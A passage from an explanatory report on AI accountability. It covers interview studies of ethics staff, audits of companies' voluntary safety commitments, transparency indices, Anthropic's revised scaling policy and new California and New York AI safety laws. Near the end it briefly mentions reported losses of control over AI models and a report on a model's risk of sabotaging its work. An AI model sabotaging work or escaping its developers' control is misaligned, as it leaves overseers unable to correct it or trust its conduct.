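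| Weighing | Ali and colleagues | Launch dates and performance measures usually take priority |
| Acting or dropping | Ali and colleagues, in part | Early reviews sometimes change products |

### Who takes part and what they can report

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. The people with the most serious stories may therefore be missing, which would make the industry look better than it is. But people who left a job in frustration may also be more willing to talk than people whose companies quietly followed their advice. Interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but a sample like this cannot show how common it is. Vlasceanu and her colleagues plan to test their findings in a larger survey of engineers.

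Participants can also report only what they saw. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning may not know that the manager passed it on, or that another team had already run the tests. Managers have their own reasons to rate their products generously. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of managers rated the integration of ethical principles into their products as moderately or extremely effective.

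Written records can also mislead, because anyone counting the ethics statements that accompany research papers would record false ones as compliance. One AI researcher in the same survey said of writing these statements, "Honestly I lie", and always used the same two sentences to say that the work posed no risk.

Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, argues that interviews and documents produced after a system is finished leave out the options developers rejected and why. From October to December 2023, Wu observed a small AI laboratory at a non-governmental organisation while its staff built a system for summarising conferences. Researchers who watch the work as it happens need not rely on people's memories, but developers may behave differently when someone is taking notes. A large company is also less likely than a small charity to let an outsider into its meetings.

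None of these studies compares companies that have guidelines with similar companies that do not. Ali and colleagues' interviewees struggled to influence products even though many technology companies had published principles, but they might have had less influence without them. Baldwin and colleagues have published the responses they collected, so other researchers could attempt a rough comparison. Of the 60 managers who described their company's efforts to promote ethics, 36 said it had put guidelines in place, and about 20 did not. With groups that small, the managers' ratings would have to differ by nearly 40 percentage points for researchers to detect the difference reliably. Companies that adopt guidelines probably also differ from the others in other ways.

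Software companies already track bugs from the first report to the final fix. The triage provider could track ethical concerns the same way, recording when someone raised each one, who decided what to do about it and why. Researchers could then count how many concerns led to a change and how many the provider dropped because of a deadline. The man's family could also find out whether anyone had warned the provider about the version that gave him a low priority.

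## Records of what companies did after making voluntary commitments

Outsiders seldom see a company's internal records of concerns, but they can compare its public promises with what it has published since. Voluntary commitments suit this comparison because each one names a company and an action.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies followed through.

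*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them. Two researchers independently scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

On average, companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied widely from one commitment to another.

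| Commitment | Example of what companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI content | Watermarks for images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | Describing a model's abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Protecting children and privacy | 55% |
| Sharing information | Telling other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
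| Helping with society's greatest challenges | Research on climate change or cancer | 35% |
| Reports from outsiders | Rewards for people who find flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | Protecting a model's parameters from theft | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two average scores for securing model weights. Its summary gives 17 per cent and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but its table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent. In either case, most companies had published nothing that earned them a point for protecting their models from theft.

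The score for labelling is high partly because companies that make no images or sound received full marks automatically. This gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average would fall from 53 to about 47 per cent.

### What counts as empowering a team

Many of the promises were too vague to score as written. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. A company could claim to have done this by hiring one more person or praising the team in a speech.

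Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a two-part test. A company had to name such a team publicly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, on evidence such as safety assessments before a model's launch and permission to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described its AI ethics engineering team and some of the team's work but received no point because the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power.

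The test is sensible, since the ethics specialists whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often had a team and a title but could not require changes. But Adobe would have passed a looser test, and Google might have failed a stricter one. A company with a low score can also say it never promised what the researchers measured. Wang and colleagues say the vague wording was a main reason the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

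The scope of the commitments was uncertain. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so on a strict reading it did not apply to a company that never built such a model. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model.

They were also lenient in giving credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

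### Disclosure, conduct and the missing comparison

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little published evidence that a company had kept its commitment. The company may have kept it without saying so, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies have the strongest reason to withhold details about security, since those details could help an attacker. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is possible.

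A point is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used only the companies' own documents. Anthropic received a point for having a programme to detect employees who might steal a model, but nobody outside the company tested whether the programme would catch them.

The study also cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies had signed, so there was no group of similar companies that had not signed to compare them with. Every company met the indicator for reporting its model's capabilities, but companies would probably have reported these anyway to attract customers. The researchers' automated searches went back to January 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so some of the credited actions may have happened before the promises.

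Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. The two groups signed only two months apart, so Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely to reflect how well the first group's practices already fitted the commitments than the extra time it had to act on them.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership itself helped earn up to two of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points, so it accounts for only a small part of the gap. The members also include some of the industry's richest companies, which can afford more safety staff and longer reports.

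Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it. The report would be more useful if the company had also described its practices on the day it signed. For example, a triage provider that promised more testing for women could say that it tests each version on 40 women with heart attacks. A year later, the hospital could compare that number with the new one.

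### A transparency score that rose and fell

If companies publish less, outsiders find it harder to check any of their promises. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products rely), including their training data, computing power, risks and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score out of 100 rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to 40.

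| Edition | Average | Highest score | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' searches |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 40 | 95 | 13 | Revised | Reports from seven companies, searches for six |

These averages are a poor measure of change over time. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies earn points by putting previously unpublished information in their reports. They did so for an average of nearly 17 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored only 14.

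The newcomers account for only part of the fall. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The revised indicators may explain some of these losses, but in some cases a company also stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and no law required it to continue.

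IBM scored highest, which shows that a large company can disclose far more than most do. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, public rankings may discourage very low disclosure but do little to raise it further.

### An index from a campaigning organisation

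The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing overall grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each pledged in some form to pause if their models came too close to a dangerous limit. All four have since weakened or voided those pledges. For example, OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do.

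The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of AI, and its priorities affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is whether the company completed the institute's survey. The reviewers, one of whom leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute even if it had kept every promise.

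The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new policies. The index can also be used to check a commitment that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. Wang and colleagues list Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among the signatories. Two years later, the institute found that neither had published a framework. They may have written frameworks privately, but there was no public record that they had kept the commitment.

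### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful case because the company has published every version. It released the first in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause development and release.

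Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy always contained an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the pledge to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

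The policy appears to have changed what the company built. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. The classifiers were part of AI Safety Level 3, a package of safeguards that mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons and the theft of models. Anthropic activated the package for the relevant models in May 2025.

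This is a company's account of its own motives, and the company might have built the classifiers anyway to protect its reputation. But the account is plausible because the policy made the safeguards a condition of launching a model. Unlike the triage engineer who wanted more tests, an engineer who wanted more time to finish the classifiers could cite a rule that the company's leaders had already approved.

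### Revisions under pressure

Anthropic also changed the policy several times when it became harder to follow:

- **Late tests.** In its first year, the company finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months. On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) says that the delay produced better tests and that a short interval encourages rushed ones.
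- **Theft by insiders.** In May 2025, the month in which it activated the Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded sophisticated insiders generally.
- **Automated research.** One threshold was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

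Anthropic disclosed every change, and each has a reasonable explanation. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which the policy did not require for a model below the threshold. However, the company judged whether it had met its own requirements and was also free to rewrite them. An outside regulator might have approved the same changes, but Anthropic would have had to persuade it first.

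### Removing the pledge

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer included the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, with an exception linked to competitors | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or to match competitors that all have strong safeguards |
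| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Protection from theft by states | Required at higher levels of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Mostly reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Plans for safety work | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Published goals that are not binding |

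The main argument for the change is about competition. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. The company had hoped that clear results would persuade governments to act, but uncertain results made a weak case, and US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. The announcement cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state attackers.

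Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. A rule that punishes honest reporting can leave outsiders with worse information. Similarly, employers with poor audit results had a reason to decide that New York City's hiring law did not cover them.

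### The critics' answer

Critics reply that a pledge to pause was valuable because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. Anthropic would have attracted intense scrutiny if it had released a model without adequate safeguards, and a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high while releasing the new model is unlikely to have the same effect. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

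Williams and Freund share some of these concerns. They think competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

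They still viewed the new policy more favourably after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise, but it does not show that Anthropic had to withdraw this one. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals take over, had not yet arisen. The earlier exception also covered much of it. The new policy changed the default, so that instead of starting from strong safeguards and needing a reason to lower them, Anthropic now starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them if it is well ahead or its competitors strengthen theirs too.

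The new promises are also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could have seen whether Anthropic released a model after declaring its safeguards inadequate. To check the new promise to delay, outsiders would need to know how close competitors are to building a similar model and how good those competitors' safeguards are. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

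Conditional promises have a further weakness when every company makes them, because all the companies can keep their word without any of them ever pausing. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if other companies stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Someone else would have to arrange and check such an agreement, which is normally a job for governments.

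The April 2026 revision, however, strengthened oversight. It gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trust is now closer to being a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can obtain an independent judgement, but requesting a review does not let it stop a release. Anthropic also reported that it had met two of its published safety goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which the company could meet by starting them, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

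### Frameworks that other companies copied

The best evidence that voluntary frameworks matter is that other companies followed Anthropic in adopting them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Anthropic had said it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards.

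The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Governments were also pressing for frameworks, and some companies may have written theirs because of the Seoul commitments. The summit's organisers may in turn have taken the idea from Anthropic. Imitation can also weaken commitments, as critics of version 3.0 fear. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause may have copied one another or all responded to the same competition.

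A company can adopt a framework without giving anyone the power to enforce it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and that Google DeepMind has not made clear who can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Safety specialists at either company may therefore still have to rely on persuading its leaders.

### California and New York

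Laws now require some of what these companies had promised voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and a similar law in Illinois will take effect in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

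The New York law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenues above $500 million have the strictest duties, and must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026.

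New York's RAISE Act mainly adds two things to a voluntary framework: a body that companies report to and consequences for breaking the rules. A new state office will receive the incident reports, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office is still small, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire only in September.

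Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. The fines alone are unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much more from an early release, although an official finding of a violation could damage its reputation or help someone who sues it.

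These laws weaken the claim that voluntary promises only delay regulation. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's rules. But legislators adopted only part of what the early frameworks contained. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three state laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

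That approach suits systems that learn, because a company can revise its framework as its models change, but the company can also weaken the framework. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic also wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so a state cannot necessarily enforce a promise in the voluntary policy.

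The laws also leave out most harms. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One man's heart attack in a waiting room is far below that threshold. Under the part of the critical incident definition that covers a company's loss of control over a model, an event counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified under that part.

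Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that after the attack OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices. The suit relies on general laws, under which a company's voluntary statements can have legal consequences if they mislead people.

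New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. This may make companies more candid with the state, but researchers such as Wang and colleagues will still depend on what companies choose to publish. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, a researcher relying on OpenAI's publications would have found about a third of the incidents.
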